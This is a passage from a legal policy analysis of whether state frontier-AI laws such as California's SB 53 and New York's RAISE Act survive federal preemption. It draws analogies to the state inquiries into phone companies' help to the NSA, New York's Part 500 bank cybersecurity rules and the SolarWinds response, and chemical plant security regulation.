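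There is also little sign that state duties have discouraged cooperation. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026, four months after SB 53 took effect. They may have had stronger reasons to sign, including fear of federal action, so the timing does not prove that the state law has no effect. But a challenger would need evidence that a company had refused a test or withheld results because of California's law. In *Garamendi*, Eizenstat had told the state that its law was already threatening the cooperation the international commission depended on.

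The bargaining argument has a similar weakness. SB 53 makes developers publish documents that the largest ones already published voluntarily, so it revealed little that a president could have used in negotiations. In *Crosby*, Congress had told the President to negotiate about Burma and given him specific sanctions to bargain with. A challenger to SB 53 would need something comparable from Congress on disclosing AI risks. The carmakers cited a president's general wish to keep his options open, and that did not help them.

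Export law is a federal policy set by statute, but the states' disclosure duties rarely affect it. Massachusetts penalised companies for transactions that Congress had deliberately allowed, whereas California does not penalise a developer for exporting a model with a federal licence or for refusing to export one without it. The Commerce Department's discretion over exports does not include a general power to decide what a company tells Californians about its safety tests.

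States can also argue from Congress's inaction. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to an article by Andy Jung of the advocacy group TechFreedom for WLF, a legal foundation in Washington. In *Barclays*, the Court treated Congress's decision not to act as a reason to leave the state law alone. A challenger could quote *Garamendi* on congressional silence, but in that case silence helped a president who had already made agreements with foreign governments. The Senate vote does not authorise SB 53, but it makes it harder to argue that Congress has implicitly reserved the whole subject for the federal government.

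Jung believes that constitutional law supports federal oversight of AI, but his article does not rely on *Zschernig*, *Crosby* or *Garamendi*. He argues that only Congress can preempt state AI laws broadly, because lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time. If foreign affairs preemption were an easy way to remove these laws, their opponents would have less need to ask Congress for a statute.

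On the present facts, the states have the better argument against a challenge to SB 53 or RAISE as a whole. The laws serve a traditional purpose and do not single out any country or conflict with any known agreement. A challenger's best precedent depended on a diplomatic settlement, and the Supreme Court has since read that precedent narrowly. A judge could still decide otherwise, because the Court has never explained exactly when *Zschernig* applies and has not considered a law about a technology as important to national security as frontier AI.

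### How a state could weaken its position

Officials could create a problem by how they enforce a neutral law. New York's RAISE Act requires privately held developers to disclose large owners of any nationality, which is unobjectionable on its face. But if the state office distrusted frameworks from Chinese-owned companies because it assumed that Beijing could force the companies to lie, New York would be judging a foreign government's honesty, as Oregon's probate courts did. A court might stop that practice and leave the rest of the act in force. The office would be safer asking every company for the same evidence that it had followed its framework.

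If California copied Massachusetts and refused state contracts to any company that licensed a frontier model to customers in China, it would be adding its own sanction to the federal export rules. The state could not defend the boycott by saying it was only choosing its suppliers, because the Court rejected that defence in *Crosby*. It could more safely require all its suppliers to protect model weights against theft by anyone.

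A diplomatic agreement could also change the answer. If the United States and China agreed to exchange reports of serious AI incidents in confidence, and each promised not to publish the details, a California rule requiring developers to publish those details would raise a serious *Garamendi* question. The state would argue that *Medellín* confined *Garamendi* to the settlement of claims, and the President's lawyers would argue that the conflict was as clear as the one in *Garamendi*. The President's lawyers would have a much stronger case if the Senate approved the agreement as a treaty that courts could enforce directly, or if Congress enacted it as a statute. Even then, SB 53's confidential incident reports might be compatible with the agreement. The court would have to compare what the two governments had promised with what California makes public.

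## State investigations of phone companies that helped the NSA

In 2006, officials in five states tried to find out whether phone companies had given customer records to the NSA. Unlike the foreign affairs cases, these investigations involved states asking American companies about secret federal work. The federal government sued to stop all five. A judge rejected its main arguments in 2007, and the government won in 2009 only because Congress had by then passed a statute.

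### What the states asked

In late 2005 newspapers reported that the NSA was eavesdropping on people inside the United States without warrants. On 11 May 2006, *USA Today* reported that the agency had also been collecting the call records of millions of Americans from their phone companies. Federal officials would neither confirm nor deny the second report.

States had long regulated phone companies and protected their customers' privacy, so customers and civil-liberties groups complained to state officials. Judge Vaughn Walker of the federal district court in San Francisco later described the resulting demands in *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (2007).

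| State | Who asked | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | Public Utilities Commission | An oath from a Verizon officer that seven earlier statements were true |
| New Jersey | Attorney General | From ten carriers, federal demands for call records and documents identifying the customers affected |
| Missouri | Two public service commissioners | From AT&T, the number of customers affected and the kinds of data disclosed |
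| Connecticut | The American Civil Liberties Union, in a proceeding before the state utility regulator | From the carriers, their privacy policies and any disclosures to the government |
| Vermont | Department of Public Service | From AT&T and Verizon, the number of customers affected, agency by agency |

Maine asked for less than the other states did. Its commission wanted a senior Verizon officer to swear that the company's press releases were true. Verizon had told the commission that it could not discuss national-security matters, but it had also pointed to those releases, which denied that it had given the NSA any call records. The commission said the statements might settle the complaint if they were true.

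Some companies argued that states could not even open an investigation. AT&T (2006) told Rhode Island's regulator, which had received a similar complaint, that an inquiry was neither appropriate "nor even possible".

### The federal government's arguments

In its complaint against Maine's commissioners, the United States (2006) claimed "exclusive control" over intelligence gathering, national security, foreign affairs and military affairs. It also cited three statutes. One states that no law requires the disclosure of the NSA's activities, another requires the Director of National Intelligence to protect sources and methods, and the third makes it a crime to disclose classified information about communications intelligence.

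The government also relied on the state secrets privilege, a rule of evidence that lets it keep military and intelligence secrets out of a lawsuit. The head of the responsible agency must formally claim the privilege, and a judge decides whether the claim is valid. If it is, the evidence is excluded no matter how much a party needs it, and sometimes the case cannot continue without it. Only the federal government can claim or waive the privilege, so a phone company cannot do either. The privilege protects particular information but does not bar a state legislature from regulating a whole subject.

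John Negroponte, the Director of National Intelligence, argued that even a truthful denial could do harm. If officials denied programmes that did not exist but refused to comment on those that did, anyone could tell which were real by comparing the answers. On that view, Maine's request for a sworn denial was dangerous for much the same reason as New Jersey's demand for documents.

Judges had already begun to disagree about the privilege. In *Hepting v. AT & T Corp*, a suit by AT&T customers, Walker (2006) refused to dismiss the case on that ground. Judge Kennelly, who was hearing a similar suit in Illinois, attributed the refusal largely to the government's public statements about its interception of calls.

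### A judge sides with the NSA in Maine

When Verizon did not supply the oath, Maine's commission ordered it to appear at a contempt hearing set for 9 February 2007. The day before the hearing, Judge Woodcock blocked it in *United States v. Adams*. He wrote that the commission was "acting beyond its depth" in judging how its order would affect national security. The commission had said it was asking only for what "terrorists already know", but Woodcock would not accept a utility regulator's assurance on that point over the NSA's warning.

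He saw no sign that the commissioners had ever had a procedure for reviewing classified material, whereas the San Francisco court had already used one, though he did not think them incapable of understanding the issues. This is a specific and persuasive version of the competence argument, because a state office that cannot safely store or read a secret is a poor place to decide whether a company must reveal it.

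Woodcock also thought the federal government was likely to win the case, so the ruling gives some support to the claim about authority. But he relied on the federal government's general power over national security and did not analyse whether any particular statute overrode Maine's order. He had only hours to write the decision, and he accepted that the government might be hiding an improper relationship with Verizon. The injunction was meant to preserve the status quo until a court could find out.

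### The 2007 ruling

A week later, a judicial panel moved the state cases to San Francisco, where Walker was already handling the customers' suits. On 24 July 2007 he refused to grant the federal government judgment against any of the five states.

Walker found that the inquiries affected national-security interests, so he let the federal government sue even though no statute authorised it to. The government still had to show that a legal rule barred the inquiries, and he considered each one it proposed.

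**Immunity from state regulation.** A state may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against those who deal with it. Walker held that the states had done neither. Their demands imposed duties only on the carriers, and their laws treated an unauthorised disclosure to the NSA like one to anyone else.

The government argued that federal statutes preempted the state investigations because they left states no room to act on foreign intelligence. But the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the main federal law on such surveillance, includes a procedure for people who seek surveillance records in state proceedings. Walker inferred that Congress had not meant to exclude the states.

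He also found no conflict between the state investigations and the statutes that protect intelligence secrets. If a state asked for something secret, the government could intervene and claim its privilege. The criminal statute covered only information that an agency had specifically marked for restricted distribution, and the government had not even acknowledged receiving the phone records.

The government cited executive orders on the handling of classified information. Walker answered that executive orders "in and of themselves, do not preempt state law". They do so only when they are necessary to carry out a federal statute, and the government had not shown that these orders were.

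The government relied on *Zschernig* for its foreign-affairs argument, but Walker saw no attempt by any state to make its own foreign policy. The laws behind the investigations dealt with utilities and privacy, and any effect on foreign relations was incidental.

So a federal court held that state demands for information about an alleged secret intelligence programme were not barred by their subject alone, even though that subject is far closer to national security than a published safety plan. The ruling has limits as a precedent because it came from a single trial judge, Walker, who postponed the question of state secrets until an appeals court had decided *Hepting*. The states accepted that the privilege might cover some of what they wanted, and the government accepted that it did not cover everything. The states could therefore pursue their demands, but the privilege could still prevent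 them from getting some of the information.

Vermont tried to use that opening in October 2007, when its Public Service Board restarted its inquiry with a narrower scope. By then, Verizon and AT&T had told members of Congress that they gave customer information to law enforcement in many kinds of cases. The board wanted to know whether the companies' privacy policies described those practices accurately, and whether Verizon had misled the state.

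### Congress bars the investigations

The Senate intelligence committee did not want to wait for the appeals. In October 2007 it reported that the government "may yet prevail" against the states but that the outcome was uncertain. The committee accepted that states had an important role in regulating communications companies, but thought they should have no role in regulating the companies' relationship with intelligence agencies.

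Congress adopted that distinction in section 803 of the FISA Amendments Act, which became law on 10 July 2008. When an "electronic communication service provider" has allegedly assisted an intelligence agency, a state may not investigate the alleged assistance, require anyone to disclose information about it, impose an administrative sanction on the provider for it, or sue to force disclosure. The ban covered investigations already under way, and Vermont's Department of Public Service "reluctantly concluded" that its original inquiry could not continue.

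But the state's Public Service Board apparently did not end the inquiry, and officials from all five states opposed the government's renewed request for judgment. Walker decided all the cases together on 3 June 2009, in another ruling titled *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation*. The states argued that section 803 invaded powers the Tenth Amendment reserves to them. They relied on *Printz v. United States* (1997), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make local police run background checks on gun buyers. Walker replied that section 803 did not conscript state officials into federal service. It only prohibited them from acting, which he thought was "especially uncontroversial" where the subject was intelligence.

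The states then asked him to block only the questions about the NSA. He refused, because the states had started all these inquiries to learn about cooperation with the agency. He blocked even harmless-looking questions, such as those about a company's published privacy policy. He added that a state could ask the same questions in a new investigation if something other than intelligence work had prompted it.

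The same judge reached opposite results in the same disputes because of the new statute. This is somewhat encouraging for those who believe that only the federal government should regulate frontier AI, since Congress needed only about two years to end the state inquiries and the constitutional objections failed. But the episode is poor support for the view that states are already excluded, because the government would not have needed section 803 if national security had been enough by itself.

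### Does section 803 reach AI developers?

In their phone inquiries, Maine and New Jersey wanted to know what the NSA had done with a company's help. Under their frontier AI laws, California, New York and Illinois instead ask what a developer's own model can do, how the developer tests it and what has gone wrong. A developer could answer nearly all of those questions even if it had never dealt with a federal agency.

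Section 803 may nevertheless cover AI developers, because its definition of a provider extends well beyond phone companies. The definition, in the US Code's *Protection of Persons Assisting the Government*, includes providers of "electronic communication service" and "remote computing service", terms borrowed from federal privacy law. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that companies that run chatbots fit at least one of these categories, since a prompt and its answer are electronic communications. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that a panel of lawyers agreed that many chatbots probably fit both. Pfefferkorn was writing about police warrants, but the same definitions apply in section 803.

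In April 2024 Congress widened the definition to include other service providers with access to equipment that stores or transmits communications. That change adds little to the argument because, according to a statement in the Congressional Record (2024), Congress had a very small number of technology companies in mind.

Even if a developer is a provider, the ban applies only to its assistance to an intelligence agency. The US Code defines assistance broadly, as giving information, facilities "or another form of assistance". Letting the NSA test an unreleased model would fit that definition. A state could reply that Congress was dealing with companies that hand over their customers' communications, not with product tests. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and is not an intelligence agency, so the ban would not cover a test it ran alone.

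Section 803 could affect one line of a California transparency report, the one about outside evaluators. If the NSA was an evaluator, section 803 might prevent California from making the developer say so, though the developer could probably leave the NSA out under SB 53's redaction clause anyway. California should still be able to require the rest of the report, because it did not create the reporting duty to find out about the NSA. The harmless questions failed in 2009 because they had that purpose.

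### When an AI inquiry would come close

Suppose a newspaper reports in 2027 that the NSA tested a new model in a classified facility and found that it could disable a power station's control systems. The developer released the model anyway. California's Attorney General then subpoenas the company for the NSA's results.

That demand would look much like New Jersey's, and Section 803 might bar it. Even if it did not, Walker's 2007 reasoning would help California less than it helped the phone regulators, because he stressed that the government had not designated the phone records as classified. The results California sought would be classified, and the company could not lawfully give them to state lawyers who lacked clearances. If California went to court to enforce the subpoena, the government could also claim the state secrets privilege.

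Asking only for a yes or no might not avoid the problem. California might order an executive to swear that no federal test had found a dangerous ability in a model, as Maine ordered Verizon to confirm its denials. Negroponte's argument would apply, because if the company swore to this about one model and stayed silent about the next, its silence would reveal something about the second. Compelling the answer would also prevent a federal agency from weighing the risk and deciding whether to release it.

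California would have a much stronger case if it asked for records of the developer's own tests. Those records describe the company's product, and the state could compare them with the company's public statements. If the report about the NSA was the state's only reason for investigating, a judge might treat the whole investigation as an inquiry into intelligence work, as Walker did in 2009. An employee's complaint that the company had ignored its own test results would be a safer reason to investigate.

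Defence contracts raise a similar difficulty, because a state might ask which safeguards a developer removed from a version it built for the Pentagon. Section 803 would apply only if the customer was an intelligence agency, such as the NSA. For other military customers, the developer would have to rely on secrecy rules or, in California, on SB 53's exception for conflicting federal contracts. The phone regulators' laws applied to every carrier, whether or not it worked with the government. If a state instead required safety reports only from companies that sell models to the Pentagon, it would be treating federal suppliers worse than their competitors, and the federal government would have a good claim of discrimination.

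## New York's cybersecurity rules for banks and the federal security agencies

Although Congress stopped the states from asking what phone companies had done for the NSA, it has not stopped New York from regulating how banks and insurers defend themselves against foreign spies. The state's Department of Financial Services (DFS or NYDFS) has enforced cybersecurity rules known as Part 500 since 2017. The proposed version of the rules, *Cybersecurity Requirements for Financial Services Companies*, listed "nation-states" first among the threats, ahead of terrorist organisations and criminals.

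### What Part 500 requires

Part 500 applies, with limited exemptions, to businesses that operate under New York's banking, insurance or financial services laws, according to Jones Day's *NYDFS Expands Cybersecurity Regulations* (2023). It covers a foreign bank's branch in Manhattan and an insurance agency in Buffalo, though very small firms are exempt from many of its requirements. Under NYDFS's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023), a company that holds a New York licence is covered even if another government agency also regulates it. A national bank such as Citibank holds a federal charter instead, and Congress has given its supervision to a federal agency. The division between state and federal supervision of banks therefore depends on who issued the charter, although a foreign intelligence service may be equally interested in both kinds of bank.

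A covered company must assess its risks and build a security programme based on them. The programme must include limits on access to sensitive data, multifactor login, records that help detect intruders, a plan for responding to attacks, and checks on suppliers.

Every year the company must either certify that it materially complied or list each section it did not comply with and say when it will fix the problem. Big I New York, a trade association of insurance agents, says the highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must both sign the statement. The department can therefore question those two people if the statement is false.

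The company must also notify the department within 72 hours of determining that a cybersecurity incident has occurred, including one at a supplier. Big I New York's *Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents* gives technicians confirming a break-in as an example of such a determination. A bank that notices odd traffic on Monday and confirms an intrusion on Friday therefore has until the following Monday to report it.

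The department amended Part 500 substantially for the first time in November 2023. NYDFS's *NY DFS Amended Cybersecurity Regulation Overview* (2024) says the department did so because attacks had become easier to carry out and more expensive to recover from, while better defences had become affordable. Criminals could now rent ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, instead of writing their own.

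Companies must now report any extortion payment within 24 hours. Within 30 days they must also explain why they had to pay, which alternatives they considered, and how they checked that the payment complied with Treasury sanctions. The sanctions requirement makes the state rule useful to federal security policy, since some ransomware groups work for governments under American sanctions.

The amendment put heavier duties on the largest firms, which it calls "Class A" companies. Troutman Pepper (2023) notes that the department adopted some of the changes commenters had requested. SIFMA and the Bank Policy Institute's *Cybersecurity Requirements for Financial Services Companies* (2023), a letter from two trade groups for securities firms and banks, described the groups as "deeply committed" to the department's objectives, though they would probably open a letter to their members' regulator that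 way in any case.

### Penalties and one settled case

A single failure to meet a Part 500 obligation counts as a violation. The department usually settles such cases, and the company agrees to a penalty and a list of fixes.

Cybersecurity Law Report's *Two Settlements Show NYDFS Hidden Power to Use Other States Breach Laws* (2021) discusses a settlement of 14 April 2021 in which National Securities Corporation, a company licensed to sell insurance in New York, paid $3 million. Intruders had broken into the email accounts of its employees and contractors in four incidents between 2018 and 2020, exposing customers' personal data. The company reported two of the incidents late. It also had not introduced multifactor login everywhere the rules required, though it had certified that it complied in 2019.

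To prove those violations, the department needed the company's login settings, the dates of the incidents and the certificate. It did not have to know who the intruders were, and the same evidence would have been enough if they had been Russian intelligence officers.

Other penalties have also been small relative to the larger firms' revenue. GEICO and Travelers together paid $11.3 million in November 2024, in a joint case with New York's Attorney General, and PayPal paid $2 million in January 2025. A supervisor's power to suspend a licence threatens a company of that size much more than the fine does.

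### The SolarWinds intrusion

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells a program called Orion that monitors an organisation's network and so has privileged access to it. According to NYDFS's *Report on the SolarWinds Cyber Espionage Attack and Institutions’ Response* (2021), hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the process SolarWinds used to build Orion in about September 2019. In February 2020 they added malicious code, later named Sunburst. Between March and June, SolarWinds unknowingly sent the code to about 18,000 customers in routine updates.

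The hackers ignored most of these customers, but they compromised at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies before FireEye, a security firm, alerted SolarWinds on 12 December. SolarWinds told its customers the next day.

On 18 December the department told the companies it regulated to assess their exposure and to notify it if they had used a corrupted version of Orion. It also referred them to technical guidance from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Its staff then interviewed 88 companies that had been running a vulnerable version on 13 December. Of these, 36 had Sunburst, and the other 52 had only a separate flaw called Supernova, which SolarWinds announced on 24 December.

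All 88 companies had searched their systems for signs of an intruder. Sixty-six had disconnected Orion, 64 had installed a security update, 21 had blocked internet domains from a CISA list, and 14 had stopped using Orion altogether. Of the 36 with Sunburst, 34 had removed it within three days and the other two within six.

The interviews also showed that 16 of the 52 companies with only Supernova had not updated Orion since 2019 or earlier, including two that had not updated it since 2017. Their neglect may have protected them from Sunburst, which the Russians had hidden in the 2020 updates, but it left other flaws unpatched. Some companies had not classified SolarWinds as a critical supplier, although its product had privileged access to their networks.

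The department wrote that updates from August and October 2020 would have removed Sunburst if companies had installed them. But a footnote in the same report describes a company that installed the October update in December and remained vulnerable.

The department published its findings on 27 April 2021, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. It advised companies to assume that any software they install could be compromised, and to require critical suppliers to report an attack immediately, ideally to two people in different jobs. It also complained that several organisations had apparently detected part of the campaign before 13 December, and that some still had not said so publicly.

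None of this required classified information. The NSA, CISA and the FBI had publicly attributed the attack to Russian intelligence on 15 April, and the department cited their advisory. The department could not have identified the hackers itself, but it was competent to do its own part, which was asking banks and insurers whether they had repaired their systems.

It is harder to tell whether Part 500 made anyone safer. No regulated company told the department that the hackers had actively exploited its network, but other reporting suggested that the hackers had not targeted financial firms, and a company that had missed a careful intruder would have had nothing to report. The quick repairs are better evidence that the regulation helped, since a firm with a rehearsed plan should react faster than one without. However, the department did not compare the companies it regulates with similar firms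 outside Part 500.

The department's report describes no clash with the federal investigation. A regulator might leave one out, but a clash is unlikely because the state told companies to act on a flaw that SolarWinds had already announced and CISA had already written about. A state order to disclose an intrusion that the FBI was still secretly watching would carry a much greater risk of conflict.

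### Sharing warnings with Washington

The silence the department complained about is partly a legal problem, because a company that warns others of an attack may fear a lawsuit. Congress tried to reduce that fear with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is separate from the federal agency CISA despite having the same initials.

If a New York insurer finds the address of a server that an intruder used, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects it from liability for properly sharing that address with the federal government or other companies. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) notes that the protection extends to antitrust law, which might otherwise worry competitors who exchange information. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* lists further safeguards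 on disclosure, legal privilege and regulatory use. Regulators, including state regulators, generally may not use the shared address to punish the insurer for lawful conduct.

The act also expressly overrides state laws that restrict the sharing it authorises. Congress displaced state rules that would have obstructed federal work, but it did not take over the whole subject of cybersecurity. New York adopted Part 500 two years later.

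The act's original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The latest stopgap funding law keeps it in force until 11 December 2026. As of 1 December, Congress had not agreed on funding beyond that date, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*.

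The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act to 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has refused to allow a long renewal unless it also stops federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the act with the agency.

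So far the uncertainty seems to have done limited harm. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though new participants may have stayed away. He also said that two other changes had affected cybersecurity over the past year: CISA was issuing fewer alerts, and NIST was adding context to only some software flaws. He blamed both on cuts in staff and money.

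Those cuts matter to state regulators, who rely on federal warnings. When New York alerted companies to the SolarWinds attack, it could refer them to an alert CISA had issued the day before. If CISA had published nothing, the department would have depended on SolarWinds and private security firms for information.

State and local agencies also exchange warnings through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which is run by a nonprofit. It can warn a county in Ohio about a recent attack on a city in Texas. The federal government paid for much of its work until their funding agreement ended on 30 September 2025, the same day the 2015 act first expired. The centre then began charging for membership, which is hardest on small towns with little to spend on security.

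**The Treasury and bank regulators.** A bank with a New York charter also has a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and state and federal examiners divide or share much of the work. The Treasury chairs a committee on the security of the financial system, whose members include federal regulators and associations of state bank and insurance supervisors. These arrangements give New York's department regular contact with federal officials, whom a state AI office would have to seek out if it had no similar arrangements.

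The Treasury also runs Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse in which companies and government agencies find and repair software flaws, partly in response to more capable AI. Industry groups told House leaders in July that the programme depended on the 2015 act's protections, according to Federal News Network. So if that federal act lapsed, a federal security programme could be weakened without any state interference.

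### The cost of reporting to several governments

In 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which created a general duty to report cyberattacks. The duty depends on a rule that CISA has not finished. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agency missed deadlines in October 2025 and May 2026. *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (Mondaq) reports that CISA then missed a September target and sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October. The rule was still there on 10 November, when *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) described an expanded reporting form.

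CISA estimated that its 2024 incident-reporting proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, including energy, health care and finance, which is more than any state regulator could reach. But New York has required its banks and insurers to report incidents since 2017. The federal duty will probably take effect in early 2027, nearly five years after Congress acted, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). If New York had waited for a federal rule, it would have had no reporting duty of its own during the SolarWinds attack.

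Once the rule takes effect, many companies will have overlapping duties. They already face several, some of which Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* describes.

| Who must receive the report | From whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| DFS | Companies with New York financial licences or charters | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred; 24 hours after an extortion payment |
| CISA, under the proposed rule | Many organisations in critical sectors | 72 hours after reasonably believing that an incident occurred; 24 hours after a ransom payment |
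| Federal bank regulators | Banks they supervise | 36 hours after determining that a serious incident occurred |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Companies with publicly traded shares | Four business days after determining that an incident is material to investors |
| Defense Department | Cleared defence contractors | 72 hours |

Suppose a state-chartered, publicly traded bank in Albany determines at 9 a.m. on a Monday that ransomware has shut down its payment system and that investors would consider the attack important. It must tell its federal supervisor by 9 p.m. on Tuesday, DFS by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and investors by the end of Friday. If it pays the ransom at noon on Wednesday, it must tell DFS by noon on Thursday. Under the proposed rule, it might also have to report both the attack and the payment to CISA by Thursday.

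The bank's lawyers and engineers would have to fill out these forms while they were trying to restore payments. This is a burden, but not a legal conflict, because the bank can meet every deadline. It could write one account of the facts early and adapt it for each recipient.

Federal officials say they want to reduce the duplication. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the new rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The proposed exception applies when a company reports to another federal agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. The Albany bank might therefore avoid a separate CISA report by notifying its federal supervisor, but not by notifying DFS.

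New York could itself remove more of the duplication by accepting a copy of the federal report. The department would still learn about an attack at the same time as the federal agencies. The state's RAISE Act is already a model for this, since it lets a designated federal standard substitute for the state's own reporting rule.

### The AI office in the same department

The amended RAISE Act puts New York's AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which is best known for supervising banks but has some practical advantages for this role. The department already receives confidential reports on a 72-hour deadline. In 2019 it set up a cybersecurity division, which it says was the first at any American financial regulator. The companies it supervises pay for much of its work, and large AI developers will pay for the new office in a similar way.

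A new agency would have needed years to build this, and its staff would have had to learn how to question a company during an emergency. The department's experience with attacks through suppliers would also be useful if an intruder tampered with a software package that every AI developer used. The SolarWinds questions would be a sensible place to start: which version did you run, when did you remove it, and what did you find in your records?

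But an AI developer's safety is harder to examine than a bank's computer security. An examiner can check whether a server opens with only a password, and experts broadly agree that it should not. They have no equally settled test for whether a determined user can get around a model's refusal to help with a pathogen. Part 500 sets minimum defences, such as multifactor login, whereas RAISE mainly requires developers to describe their own practices and follow them. New York would therefore have stronger grounds to penalise a bank for a weak login than an AI developer with the same weakness that had never promised better security.

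The department also has less power over AI developers. A bank needs permission to operate, and the department can withdraw a licence it has issued, but a frontier developer needs no such licence to release a model in New York. Banks have dealt with examiners for generations and employ teams to answer their questions, while AI developers are only beginning to build such teams.

Congress has also been clearer about the states' role in finance. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 sets federal rules for protecting customers' financial data and allows states to adopt stronger protections. No federal statute gives states similar permission for frontier AI, so New York cannot cite one to defend RAISE, though RAISE can still be valid without it.

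The department's AI office may also have no comparable group against which to judge a slow or careless response, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, each with its own models and methods. After SolarWinds, by contrast, the department interviewed 88 companies and found that 34 of the 36 with Sunburst had removed it within three days, so it could ask the other two why they had taken longer.

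## State and federal security rules for chemical plants and radioactive materials

Terrorists could use either chlorine gas or radioactive caesium in an attack, but Congress has let states help regulate both, in very different ways. It let states set stricter security rules for chemical plants than the federal government's. It reserved the radiation safety of nuclear power plants to federal regulators, but lets states regulate smaller amounts of radioactive material by agreement. So a link to national security has not been enough to exclude the states from regulating either industry.

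### New Jersey's chemical plants

New Jersey passed its Domestic Security Preparedness Act on 4 October 2001, less than a month after the 11 September attacks, according to CCBJ's *New Jersey's Chemical Security Best Practices and Open Questions*. The act created a task force to oversee the state's defences. In 2003 the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection published security guidance that it had written with industry committees, and in November 2005 it made the guidance compulsory for certain plants.

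The 2005 standards covered 140 plants, according to PCI Magazine's *New Jersey Legislates to Protect Plants Against Terrorist Attacks*. Companies had to prepare plans for preventing and responding to an emergency, and to report their progress in adopting other security practices. Forty-three of the plants also came under the state's law on toxic catastrophes and had to consider whether they could reduce the danger itself, by storing less of a poisonous substance, replacing it with a safer one, or redesigning equipment so that a mistake did less harm. A plant that stopped using chlorine, for example, would have none for a terrorist to release.

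In May 2008 New Jersey extended this review to every facility that handled extremely hazardous substances, required a new review every five years, and set fines for noncompliance, as Claims Journal's *N.J. Mandates Safety Reviews for Facilities with Hazardous Chemicals* (2008) reported. The wider rule covered businesses that few people would think of as chemical plants, such as a Spotswood paper mill that used chlorine and had ranked a year earlier as the sixth most dangerous facility in the state.

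New Jersey kept much of the resulting information secret. *Chemical Security in New Jersey* (2013) found that very few people could see the plants' vulnerability assessments, and that the public could learn little about whether companies complied. State law let agencies withhold information for security reasons, but agencies interpreted that power inconsistently. Residents near a plant could not tell whether details were withheld to protect them or to protect the company, and readers of a redacted AI framework have the same problem.

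### The federal standards and the dispute over state law

In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set security standards for high-risk chemical plants. The instruction was a short section of a spending bill, section 550, with nothing on whether state rules would still apply. DHS (2006) published draft standards in December, explaining that voluntary efforts by companies would not be enough.

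The draft would have overridden state security measures, even those stricter than the federal ones, according to American City & County's *Rule Sets Anti-Terrorism Standards for Chemical Facilities*. This directly threatened New Jersey's rules. In March 2007, a Senate Environment and Public Works subcommittee held a hearing in Newark on the importance of state and local authority over plant security.

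DHS partly retreated in April 2007, when it issued its interim final rule, the *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (CFATS). The department said it would displace only state laws that conflicted or interfered with the federal rules or their purpose. The word "purpose" still left room for a broad claim. Section 550 barred the department from rejecting a company's security plan for lacking a particular measure, so a company could have argued that New Jersey was interfering with a freedom Congress had deliberately given it.

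Congress settled most of the question that December, about a year after the department first claimed it could override stricter state rules. It amended section 550 to protect a state's right to adopt or enforce any "more stringent" requirement for chemical plant security "unless there is an actual conflict" with the federal section, according to the *Authorizing Statute for the Chemical Facility Anti-terrorism Standards Regulations*. A bill described in an earlier U.S. Senate report had proposed much the same rule.

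Suppose a federal inspector accepted one guard at a plant's gate at night and New Jersey required two. The company could obey both governments by hiring the second guard. If the state had ordered the company to post its federal vulnerability assessment online, the two laws would have conflicted, because federal law kept the assessment secret. Under the clause, nobody could now challenge a state rule merely because it was stricter than the federal one. A court might still have found an actual conflict if a state rule was an obstacle to a federal purpose, as the Supreme Court did in *Geier*, the airbag case.

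**Sharing protected information with states.** The Department of Homeland Security created a category, Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information, for the assessments and plans that companies submitted. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* places it between sensitive unclassified material and classified information, and notes that the Secretary had discretion over who could see it. Section 550 allowed the Secretary to share it with state and local officials who had the necessary clearances, including police and first responders, and barred those officials from releasing it under state public-records laws. The department also generally expected them to complete its training and show a need to know.

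A fire chief in Newark could therefore learn which tank at a plant was most vulnerable without making that information public. But access was at the department's discretion, as it is for a state official who wants CAISI's test results. Although states had a guaranteed right to write stricter rules, they could be denied the federal files that might have helped them do it.

### The programme's lapse in 2023

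*Chemical Security*, a September 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, describes how the federal programme worked. Of about 45,000 facilities that handled hazardous chemicals in 2023, the department had classed about 3,200 as high-risk. Each had to write a plan that met 18 performance standards for such things as fences, access and computer security. CISA inspectors were to visit every two years and could order corrections.

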